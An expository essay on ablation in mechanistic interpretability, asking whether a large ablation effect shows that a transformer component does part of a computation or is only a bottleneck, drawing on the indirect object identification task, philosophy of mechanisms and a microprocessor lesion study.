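# Does a large effect under ablation show that a component is a mechanism or only a bottleneck?

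## What ablation is and what it measures

Ablation is a method for studying a trained neural network in which a researcher disables one part of the network and measures how much its output changes on a set of inputs. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. An older counterpart in neuroscience is the lesion study, in which neuroscientists infer that a brain region is involved in producing a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on interpretability, describes ablation as the same kind of experiment on an artificial network.

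Researchers adopted ablation because observation alone had misled them, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Early researchers plotted which words a part of a language model drew on and treated the plots as explanations. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different plots could go with identical predictions, so the plots could not establish what the model was using. Ablation changes the model and so gives causal evidence. Kadem and Zheng describe the procedure as removing a part, measuring the change in performance, and inferring from the change that the part is necessary. Removing the part and measuring the change are fairly easy, but the inference is harder and depends on how the model works and how the part is removed.

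### A transformer as a sum of parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

The computation in between runs on vectors. The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token in the text, and this becomes the running vector for that token's position. Each part of the network reads from the running vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.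 The stream does no processing of its own, and all communication between layers passes through it.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks add to the stream. An attention head assigns weights to the current position and the positions before it, collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. A layer contains a group of heads followed by an MLP block. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP block,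 a single neuron or a direction in the vector space. A component's activation is its output on a given input.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix W, and the product is the list of logits. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the prediction as a sum with one term per component:

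logits = (embedding × W) + sum over heads of (head output × W) + sum over MLP blocks of (block output × W)

The equation omits a normalisation step that rescales the stream before the multiplication, so the terms add up exactly only for a fixed scale. More importantly, the terms do not vary independently. A head in the tenth layer computes its output from a stream that already contains the outputs of the first nine layers, so changing an early component can alter many later terms.

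### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence about ablation comes from one small task. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a competent model should continue with "John". John is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for GPT-2 small, with sentences generated from 15 templates and random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name (Mary, in the example) 99.3% of the time. The task is attractive because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. It remains in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) adopts it because the answer is a single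 token, which makes scoring simple, and because there is a lot of earlier analysis to compare against.

Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of these, called name-mover heads, output the correct name. They are numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, by layer and then by head within the layer, counting from zero. At the last position of the sentence, where the model predicts the next token, they place most of their attention weight (0.59 on average) on the name that occurs once and copy that name into the stream, which raises its logit. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name's position, passed it through the part of a head that determines what the head writes, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for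 an average head. Other heads, earlier in the network, detect the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it.

### Writing in a replacement value

Let x be an input, M(x) the model's output on it, and A(x) the activation of component A. An ablation runs the model on x, replaces A(x) with some other value a, and lets all later components compute as usual from the altered stream. The result is written M(x | do(A = a)), a notation from causal inference. The "do" means that the researcher sets A to a, rather than looking for inputs on which A happens to have that value. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect*, the intervention replaces the function that normally computes A with a constant, so nothing earlier in the network affects A any longer.

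It should be noted that a component cannot simply be absent. Later layers read the stream whatever it contains, so to disable a component is always to write some value in its place. Four choices are common:

| Operation | Intervention | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | do(A = 0) | a vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | do(A = E[A(X′)]) | the component's average output over a set of inputs X′ |
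| Resample ablation | do(A = A(X′)) | its output on one input X′, drawn at random and independently of x |
| Swap | do(A = A(x′)) | its output on an input x′, chosen to match x |

On the sentence about the apple, a name mover writes a vector that favours "John". Zero ablation makes it write nothing. This is the simplest option, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to treat as a component's neutral state. Resample ablation makes the head write what it would have written for some unrelated sentence, perhaps a vector that favours "Susan". The result depends on which sentence is drawn, so researchers usually average over several. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

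Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average output over many sentences. The average removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name comes next, but keeps information they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used the same templates as the IOI sentences but had three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence has a duplicated name, so averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name was duplicated.

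Zero, mean and resample ablation have a property in common that Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make into a definition: the replacement value is statistically independent of x. No information about the current input can pass through the component. (Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, meets the same condition with the constant that damages the model least.)

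A swap does not meet this condition, because the researcher chooses x′ based on x. A suitable partner for the running example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", which should continue with "Mary". The two sentences differ in one word. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the experiment as three runs of the model, one on each prompt and a third on one of them with an activation copied from the other. If the output on the running example moves from "John" towards "Mary", the component carries something that distinguishes the two sentences.

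Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why one might prefer swapping in activations from another prompt to ablating them. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model's activations carry many pieces of information, including that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation has an effect if any of these matters. A swap with "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and a swap with the Italian version of the prompt changes the language. However, a swap cannot detect a component whose activation is the same for both prompts, even if the model depends on it heavily.

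The swap is also called activation patching, interchange intervention or causal tracing, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) also call it "resample ablation" in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Removal and swapping are worth distinguishing because the effect of one may not limit the effect of the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other for ablations of a network's weights. For example, if several components each carry a strong enough signal to decide the answer alone, swapping any one of them can flip the answer, but ablating any one leaves it unchanged because the others still carry the signal.

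### The logit difference

To say how large an effect is, one needs a scale. For IOI the usual scale is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

LD(x) = logit("John") − logit("Mary")

A positive value means the model scores the right name higher, and zero means both names get the same score. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 on a sentence makes "John" about 35 times as probable as "Mary". The effect of an ablation is the change in LD. For swaps, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copy an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered one. They then divide the change in LD by the LD gap between the two unmodified runs. A score of 0 means the copied activation restored none of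 the original logit difference, and a score of 1 means it restored all of it.

The logit difference has two advantages over the plain probability of "John". A component that promotes names in general raises both logits, and the subtraction cancels this effect. The logit difference also suits a model whose components contribute to the logits by addition. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding the same 2 to a logit might raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed.

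Ablation can lower LD because the logit for "John" falls or because the logit for "Mary" rises, so checking the two logits separately is useful. It can also lower LD by damaging the model so badly that it gives all tokens similar logits. LD is then close to zero, just as it would be if the model had lost only the information about which name to choose.

### Total and direct effect

An ablated component can change the output through its own term in the sum, or by changing what later components compute. McGrath and colleagues separate these possibilities with two definitions from causal inference. Applied to the logit difference, they read:

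total effect = LD(x | do(A = a)) − LD(x)

direct effect = LD(x | do(A = a), every other component kept at its value on x) − LD(x)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, since it lets every later component react.

An invented model shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that on the apple sentence, component A adds 1.0 to the logit difference and also writes a signal into the stream. A later component, B, adds 2.5 if the signal is present and nothing otherwise. The rest of the model adds 0.5 either way.

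| Run | A | B | Rest | LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| A set to zero, B free to react | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A set to zero, B kept at its original value | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The total effect of ablating A is 0.5 − 4.0 = −3.5. The direct effect is 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0, and the remaining −2.5 passes through B. Ablating B gives −2.5 on both measures, because nothing after B reacts to it. A is therefore more important by total effect, but B is more important by direct effect. A component's total effect can also be smaller than its direct effect, when a backup component contributes more after the ablation.

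Real models show similar gaps. In a DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters, given prompts that call for a fact, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Only components that write at the final position can have a direct effect, since information at an earlier position needs a later attention head to carry it there. Wang and colleagues located the name movers with a measure closely related to the direct effect, which keeps the other attention heads fixed but lets the MLP blocks respond.

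Neither number shows what a component does. In the invented model, the −2.5 that passes through B would be the same whether A's signal identified the repeated name or was the same on every sentence and B needed it to operate. Likewise, if a researcher ablates a component of GPT-2 small and the model no longer answers "John", that result alone doesn't show whether the component identifies the name or supplies a fixed signal that other components need.

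## What counts as a mechanism and what counts as a bottleneck

Intuitively, a component that identifies the repeated name performs part of the computation that selects "John", whereas one that supplies a fixed signal only allows that computation to run. Philosophers of science have tried to make this kind of distinction precise for brains and cells, and much of their writing also applies to neural networks.

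### Mechanisms

The usual starting point is the definition in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from set-up to termination conditions. The paper's main example is the rise in voltage inside a nerve cell. The entities include sodium ions and a protein that forms a channel through the cell's membrane. Spreading voltage repels a charged part of the protein, which rotates and opens a pore, and sodium ions flow in. Each stage produces the next, so a description that omits one leaves a gap in the explanation. A part's function is the role its activity plays in the mechanism, so a function of the channel is to gate the flow of sodium.

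*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability in the broad sense as the search for explanations of this kind in neural networks. For a language model, the set-up is a prompt, the termination condition is a list of logits, and the entities are components such as heads and MLP blocks.

A mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) gives the example of a roundworm, which has no mechanism as such, only mechanisms for particular behaviours, such as backing up after a touch on the head. *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (Couch, 2011) uses the human eye, where the rods and cones are relevant to turning light into neural signals but the lens is not, although it is relevant to focusing. Likewise, we can only say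 whether an attention head is part of the mechanism once we have said which behaviour we mean.

Machamer and colleagues treat most of the set-up, which includes enabling conditions such as available energy and acidity, as part of the mechanism. By that standard, a constant vector that later heads need would also be part of the mechanism, and almost any large ablation effect would reveal a mechanism. It is more useful here to define a mechanism narrowly, as the organised parts whose input-dependent work produces a behaviour. Saying that a component "is a mechanism" is shorthand for saying that it is one of those parts.

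### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism in the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Its name is mutual manipulability. As Craver and colleagues restate it, an activity of a part X belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour of a system S if:

1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's activity changes the behaviour; and
3. some change to the behaviour changes X's activity.

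Biologists test condition 2 from the bottom up, for example by removing one of the worm's touch neurons and checking whether the worm still backs away. They test condition 3 from the top down, by tapping the worm's head and recording whether the neuron fires. An ablation is a bottom-up experiment, so it tests only condition 2, however large its effect.

Condition 3 is meant largely to exclude background conditions. Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* gives the example of gravity in a memory task where people copy a pattern of coloured blocks. A change in gravity's influence on the brain could change how people perform, but giving people the task does not change gravity. A vector that a component writes identically on every sentence is like gravity in this respect. Removing the vector changes the model's behaviour, but changing the sentence does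 not change the vector.

Philosophers disagree about how firmly the test excludes such things. Krickel treats the conditions as both necessary and sufficient, so a part that fails one of them is excluded. Craver and colleagues say the test only ever gave a sufficient condition, and that a part that passes in one direction but fails in the other remains undecided. The test also admits some parts we might want to exclude. Krickel points out that leg movements pass it for finding the exit of a maze, a standard task for studying spatial memory. Holding the legs still prevents navigation, and starting navigation moves the legs, but nobody thinks the legs store spatial memory.

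The main objection to the test concerns condition 3. Craver took the notion of an ideal intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. An intervention on one thing is ideal for testing its effect on another only if any change in the second comes about through the first. But the worm's whole reversal is made up of activities such as the firing of one neuron, so it cannot change unless some of those activities change. Nobody can alter the whole and then test separately whether the parts follow. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, conclude that condition 3 requires an impossible experiment.

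Craver and colleagues reply by redescribing the experiment. A biologist who taps the worm's head intervenes on the input to the behaviour, and the tap is a separate event from the neuron's firing. Belonging to a mechanism then means lying causally between the input and the output. They hold that four findings together are enough to establish this. For a component of a language model, the findings would be:

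- suppressing the component while the model processes the prompt changes the output;
- stimulating the component directly produces the output;
- the component becomes active when the prompt produces the output; and
- the activity that the researcher suppresses or induces is of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity that the prompt produces.

The requirement of a matching range is relevant to ablation. Craver and colleagues motivate it with the worm's touch neuron. Brushing the head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but it doesn't follow that brushing the head kills neurons. Similarly, ablating a component with a replacement value that the model never produces may show the effect of an extreme value rather than the component's role.

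The revised test avoids the impossible experiment, but it can still give the wrong result. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system that yields all four findings although no influence ever passes from input to output through the part. The part responds to the input only in one background condition and affects the output only in others. Each experiment succeeds because it happens to be run in a suitable condition. In a language model, a head might track names in one kind of sentence and influence the answer in another, so researchers should record a component and intervene on it using the same prompts.

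### Causal specificity

Two components can both make a large difference to a behaviour but give very different kinds of control over it. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses this difference as specificity and illustrates it with a radio. The power switch takes the radio from silence to sound, which is about as large a change as a radio can undergo, but only the dial selects the station.

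Biologists draw a similar line between permissive and instructive causes. Calcott (2017) explains in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* that a particular protein can work like a switch and still make an enormous difference, because its presence can trigger the formation of an entire body part.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, turned the idea into a quantity. They measure the specificity of a cause C for an effect E by the mutual information between interventions on C and the resulting values of E:

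specificity = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, and H(E | do(C)) is the uncertainty that remains once we know how the cause is set. If a radio is on and receives eight stations, and someone sets the dial to each equally often, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about the station. Knowing the dial's position removes all of it, so the dial's specificity is 3 bits. If someone instead leaves the dial fixed and flips the switch at random, the only outcomes are silence and one station, so the switch's specificity is 1 bit.

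These numbers depend on how often each setting occurs. The switch's specificity falls to about 0.08 bits if it is on 99% of the time, and to zero if it is always on. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

A component that writes the same vector on every ordinary prompt has only one state on those prompts, so its specificity is zero, no matter how much damage its removal does. Ablation adds a second state, in which the vector is missing, and the model never enters that state on its own. A large effect therefore shows that the component is at least a switch. A name mover is more like a dial, because it writes a different vector for each name and the model's answer changes accordingly.

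### Three kinds of bottleneck

A bottleneck is a component that a behaviour depends on but that does not perform the computation specific to that behaviour. This can happen in at least three ways.

A *pass-through* copies what other components have computed to the place where the model uses it. The wire between a radio's tuner and its loudspeaker is an example, and so, roughly, are the legs of the mouse in the maze. Mutual manipulability does not exclude pass-throughs, because their activity changes with the input and affects the output. Specificity doesn't exclude them either, since the wire carries as many bits about the station as the dial provides. Recognising a pass-through requires comparing what it reads with what it writes. If a copying operation could replace the component without loss, the component computes nothing new.

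A *standing condition* must hold for the behaviour to occur, but it does not vary with the input in any way that affects the answer. In a network, it might be a constant scale, or a constant offset that keeps later components in their working range.

Philosophers disagree about whether standing conditions belong to mechanisms. Craver and colleagues discuss a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the spindle between the pedal arms. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. However, pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket can't drive the bicycle. The bracket therefore fails their test for components, but they count it as one anyway. Baumgartner and Casini object that gravity, oxygen and moderate temperatures would then be components of practically everything. The only general remedy they see is to admit only those standing conditions that are parts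 of the bicycle, and they argue that the revised theory no longer has the resources to do this. The remedy would hardly help with neural networks anyway, because every component that a researcher might ablate is already part of the network. That is a reason to require that a mechanism's components do input-dependent work, and to classify components that resemble the bracket as bottlenecks.

A *shared resource* does input-dependent work for many tasks. If ablating it breaks one task, it will break others as well. This does not count against the component. To distinguish the cognitive parts of a mechanism from limbs that merely carry out a behaviour, Krickel even proposes that the cognitive parts are, roughly, those not specific to one behaviour. Sharing is a problem only when a researcher tests one task and names the component after it.

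| | Activity varies with the input | Different activity gives different answers | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working part | yes | yes | a step specific to the behaviour |
| Pass-through | yes | yes | transport of a result |
| Standing condition | no, or not in a relevant way | no | a state that other parts need |
| Shared resource | yes | usually | a general step that many tasks use |

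An ablation can have a large effect in any of the four rows. Swaps help distinguish standing conditions from the rest, and ablating the same component on several tasks helps identify shared resources. Neither test helps much to distinguish a pass-through from a working part. One component can also fit more than one category. For example, a head might write a large constant vector plus a small part that depends on the name, and removing the head removes both.

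### Function as causal role and function as history

Researchers often report that a component "has the function" of doing something, and philosophers distinguish two meanings of this phrase. In the 1970s, Robert Cummins identified a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. Couch quotes a remark by Cummins about glial cells, which are brain cells other than neurons. Glial cells are certainly part of the brain, but whether they are part of the nervous system or merely auxiliary to it depends on whether their capacities help explain how an organism responds to stimuli and coordinates its movements. That question is very close to asking whether a component is a mechanism or only a bottleneck.

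Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan tied function to history instead. On their view, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. The noise may help a doctor make a diagnosis, and so has a causal role in diagnosis, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood.

Ablation is an experiment on the finished model, so it tests a component's causal role directly but gives only indirect evidence about its history. The two might still coincide if training kept everything useful and nothing else. Training is somewhat like selection. For each batch of text, the training algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, a measure of prediction error, and then shifts the weights in a direction that should lower it. But it shifts all the weights together, without evaluating heads or neurons one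 at a time. A change that lowers the loss overall can have harmful side effects.

### Interference weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such side effects in a trained one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives nearly 17 million possible direct connections from a current token to a next-token logit, all of which pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. The model therefore cannot set each connection independently, and strengthening a useful one also strengthens or weakens others. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections of this sort that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

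Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". The largest direct connection from "IN", however, raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues derive the exact change in loss from removing a connection into a logit. For a next token that is never the right one, their formula reduces to:

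change in loss = log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w)))

Here w is the strength of the connection and p is the probability that the intact model gives to the wrong token. If w is positive, the result is always negative, so removing the connection always improves the model, by an amount that depends on p. With invented values of w = 5 and p = 0.001, the loss falls by only about 0.001. The connection is strong, but other parts of the model have already made "utions" so improbable that the connection barely affects the loss.

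This connection has no function in the historical sense, because its effect on "utions" isn't why it is there. In Cummins's sense, whether it has a function depends on which capacity we are explaining. It contributes nothing to predicting text well, but it contributes slightly to the exact probabilities that the model outputs, so a complete account of those probabilities would have to include it.

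The case is a reason not to infer a connection's function from a large weight, but it is a much weaker reason not to infer function from a large effect. Turner and colleagues estimated how much removing each connection changes the model's output probabilities. By this measure, the "utions" connection has about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective connections from "IN". In a sample of 1,111 connections of all types, both helpful connections (those whose removal raises the loss) and harmful ones had moderate effects, but only helpful ones had the largest effects. Within each type, the most effective helpful connection had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Whether the same holds for whole heads in large models is an open question. Even if it does, removing an indispensable constant vector would also raise the loss, so being helpful in this sense does not show that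 a component is a mechanism.

### Three borderline components

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have mostly avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. Some ordinary network components show why.

The first example is a normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, usually after subtracting the mean, and then applies learned constants. If the divisor doubles in the layer just before the logits, every logit halves, apart from a constant term that some versions add. An average-sized logit difference of 3.56 becomes 1.78, and "John" goes from about 35 times as probable as "Mary" to about 6 times. "John" is still the more probable name, so the layer is a standing condition if the behaviour is choosing the right name. If the behaviour is assigning the right probabilities,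 the layer helps produce the behaviour, because the divisor depends on the input.

A previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. A fixed rule, "copy from one position back", could replace it, but whether the head is only a pass-through depends on the task. If an earlier component has worked out a sum and the head moves the result along by one position, the head is a pass-through because it contributes nothing to the arithmetic. Suppose instead that the text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, and the model predicts "Smith". Elhage and colleagues explained behaviour of this kind by a pair of heads. A previous-token head records at "Smith" that the preceding token was "Mary", and a later head finds that record and copies "Smith". The shift by one position is a step in this procedure, so an explanation that left it out would be incomplete.

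Name movers are also copying heads. Unlike a plain wire, they copy from a position that depends on the sentence, although earlier heads do much of the selecting. The more of this selection a copying head does itself, the more it counts as a mechanism.

Suppose a model has a unit that adds numbers for any task that requires it, such as totalling a bill or finding the date ten days after 25 March. Ablating the unit ruins both answers. Totalling a bill is mostly addition, so the unit is plainly a working part of that behaviour. For the date, some other component has to supply the fact that March has 31 days. It would be right to say that the unit performs the addition that date calculations need, but wrong to call it the model's calendar, as a researcher who tested only dates might. Machamer and colleagues observe that researchers in every field stop explaining when they reach parts they find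 unproblematic, and that different fields stop at different places. Someone studying how a model handles dates can reasonably take addition for granted, while someone studying arithmetic has to explain how the unit adds.

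## The argument from a large effect to a function, and how it fared in brains and a microprocessor

Researchers usually ablate a component to learn what it does, and many treat a large effect as the answer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the usual practice with attention heads, in which researchers set one head's contribution to zero, measure task performance again, and interpret a drop as evidence that the head is causally responsible for some computation. But an ablation only measures how much the output depends on the head, so researchers need further premises to conclude that the head is responsible for a computation.

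### Why researchers trust ablation

The main alternative to intervening on a network is probing, which means training a separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from a component's activations. If a probe can predict from a head's output which name occurs twice, the output contains that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. Ablation addresses this weakness because removing information that the model doesn't use should leave the model's output unchanged.

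Ablation has also overturned conclusions that seemed obvious from observation. Some neurons are selective, meaning that they respond strongly to one kind of input, such as cat faces, and weakly to others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review experiments that tested whether networks rely on such neurons. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues found, partly by ablating single neurons, that highly selective neurons were no more important to a network's performance than unselective ones, and perhaps less. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest ablated a language model's well-known sentiment neuron, which tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and the model's ability to label sentiment hardly changed. The evidence is mixed, since Dalvi and colleagues found in the same year that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating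 less selective ones. But in each case ablation provided evidence about whether the network used the neurons, which recording their activity could not.

McGrath and colleagues cite Leavitt and Morcos for the suggestion that ablation is a gold standard for evidence in interpretability, but Leavitt and Morcos's own assessment is more qualified. They rank four versions of a hypothesis about selective neurons. The version that predicts only a drop in accuracy after ablation earns the grade "average" because it makes a causal claim and specifies an experiment that could refute it. The "strong" version also predicts that the drop will be proportional to the neuron's selectivity and will occur on inputs containing the relevant feature, and it predicts how the drop will compare with the one from ablating a direction spread over many neurons.

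Leavitt and Morcos also point out that, however good the prediction, ablation tests a network that learned its task with the neuron present. It can show that this network now depends on the neuron, but not that a network needs such a neuron to do the task. To study that question, they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that the networks could largely do without it.

### The argument in four premises

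Suppose that ablating a head in GPT-2 small lowers the average logit difference on the indirect object task from 3.56 to nearly zero. A researcher concludes that the head does part of the work of choosing the name. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The ablation removes the information that the component carries and does nothing else.
2. The lost information was about this input, so the component was not merely supplying a standing condition.
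3. That information serves this behaviour in particular.
4. Apart from lacking the information, the rest of the network works as it did before.

Therefore, the component does part of the work behind the behaviour.

Each premise excludes a different explanation of the same large effect. If the replacement value is harmful, the drop may come from the replacement, whatever the head was doing before. If the head writes the same vector on every sentence, later components may need that vector to operate, even though it carries no information about John or Mary. If the head does something that all text processing requires, such as tracking word order, ablating it will make the model fail at this task and many others. The ablation may also stop later components from doing jobs that never depended on the head's information. In language models, later components sometimes compensate for an ablation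 instead, which makes its effect too small.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that the component supplies information that the behaviour uses, not that it computed the information. A pass-through can satisfy all four, since it carries information about the input that the behaviour uses, and removing it need not disturb anything else.

### Ablation in causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction describes more formally what an ablation can establish. It specifies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. The researcher defines a few high-level variables, states how the network's activations determine their values, and matches interventions on the network with interventions on the simple model. The summary is exact if the two models agree under all the matched interventions.

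*Causal Abstraction* applies this to ablation with only three variables. X is the input, Y is the output, and Z is 1 if the researcher has ablated the component and 0 otherwise. The output is then:

Y = f(X) if Z = 0

Y = d(X) if Z = 1

Here f is the behaviour of the intact network and d is the degraded behaviour the researcher expects. The summary is exact if the ablated network produces d.

In the three-variable model, X and Z both affect Y, but X does not affect Z. The model therefore omits any dependence of the component's activation on the input. In the actual network, that dependence may be very detailed, and it would make the component a working part. For example, one hypothetical head might identify the repeated name, while another writes a fixed vector that the name movers need. If ablating either head makes the network choose between the two names at random, f and d are the same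 for both heads. The same three-variable model then summarizes both cases exactly, so it cannot distinguish a mechanism from a bottleneck. *Causal Abstraction* similarly says that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept, but "they do not characterize how that concept is used."

A large effect is not enough to show even that the model uses a concept. In this formalism, the researcher first specifies which behaviour should degrade and how. If the concept is "dog" and the task is captioning images, a successful ablation makes captions of dog images inaccurate and leaves other behaviour unchanged. A single score on a single task does not measure whether other behaviour changed.

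### Lesions in a microprocessor

One way to test the inference is to apply it to a system people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in early computers and game consoles. Engineers can explain it at every level, from single transistors to the circuits that add numbers, store them and decode instructions. Another team had photographed the chip and built a simulator that tracks the state of every transistor, so Jonas and Kording could damage each simulated transistor in turn.

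They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours. They forced each of the 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, then started each game and checked whether the processor got far enough to draw the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of all transistors |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1,560 | 44% |
| two | 200 | 6% |
| one | 186 | 5% |
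| none | about 1,565 | 45% |

A neuroscientist who found 186 transistors that were each necessary for exactly one of three games might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for any game. Removing a transistor might stop only one game because that game is the only one of the three that uses a certain instruction before its first frame. A fourth game might use the same instruction, and the transistor would then no longer be necessary for just one game.

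The false premise in this case is that the component serves this behaviour in particular. The 186 transistors would pass an obvious check of that premise, because damaging each of them stopped one game and left two others running. A check across only three behaviours evidently provides little evidence for the premise.

The argument's conclusion can still be true despite the experiment. A transistor in an adder does part of the work whenever a game adds two numbers, so it is part of that game's computation in a modest sense, though it would be a mistake to name it after the game. The 1,560 transistors that all three games need are harder to interpret. Some presumably belong to the clock circuits that synchronize the chip, and others to circuits that process the game's data. The clock is a background condition for the computation, whereas the data circuits do work that depends on the input,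 but lesioning one of these transistors in either kind of circuit stops all three games.

This is partly due to the experiment's design. The yes-or-no measure of whether a first frame appears cannot distinguish a slightly wrong calculation from a chip that has stopped. Accuracy can have the same defect in language models, according to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, because further damage cannot lower it once it has reached its floor. Forcing a transistor on also makes it conduct when the computation requires it to be off, so some games may have failed because of a false signal rather than a missing one.

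Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled the code the processor ran. If the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, a lesion would have affected one known function. They are less hopeful about lesions to larger pieces, such as the entire graphics chip. Damaging them might reveal roughly where functions are, but Jonas and Kording regard location as only a first step towards understanding.

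Recording activity without intervening did no better than lesions. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn, although the five they examined have no direct role in setting it. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that either method can identify a function when the researcher has no hypothesis about what functions to look for.

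### The radio and the songbird

Removing a part can change what the other parts do, even in a system that does not reorganise itself after damage, such as a processor. Richard Gregory, a British psychologist of perception, used a radio to illustrate this in an interview for Web of Stories. Removing a part may make a radio howl, but this does not mean that the part was a howl suppressor. The remaining parts form a different system, and each works differently because its surroundings have changed. Gregory thought that many neurologists overlooked this when they assumed that a piece of brain tissue had been preventing whatever symptom appeared after its removal.

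Someone studying a language model could make the same mistake. If ablating a head raises the logit for "Mary", the head may have been suppressing "Mary". Or the ablation may have disturbed a later component, which then promoted "Mary" although it never does so in the intact model. This can happen even though the model's weights stay fixed. Each later component still computes the same function of its input, but the ablation has changed that input, so the component's output may be very different from its usual contribution.

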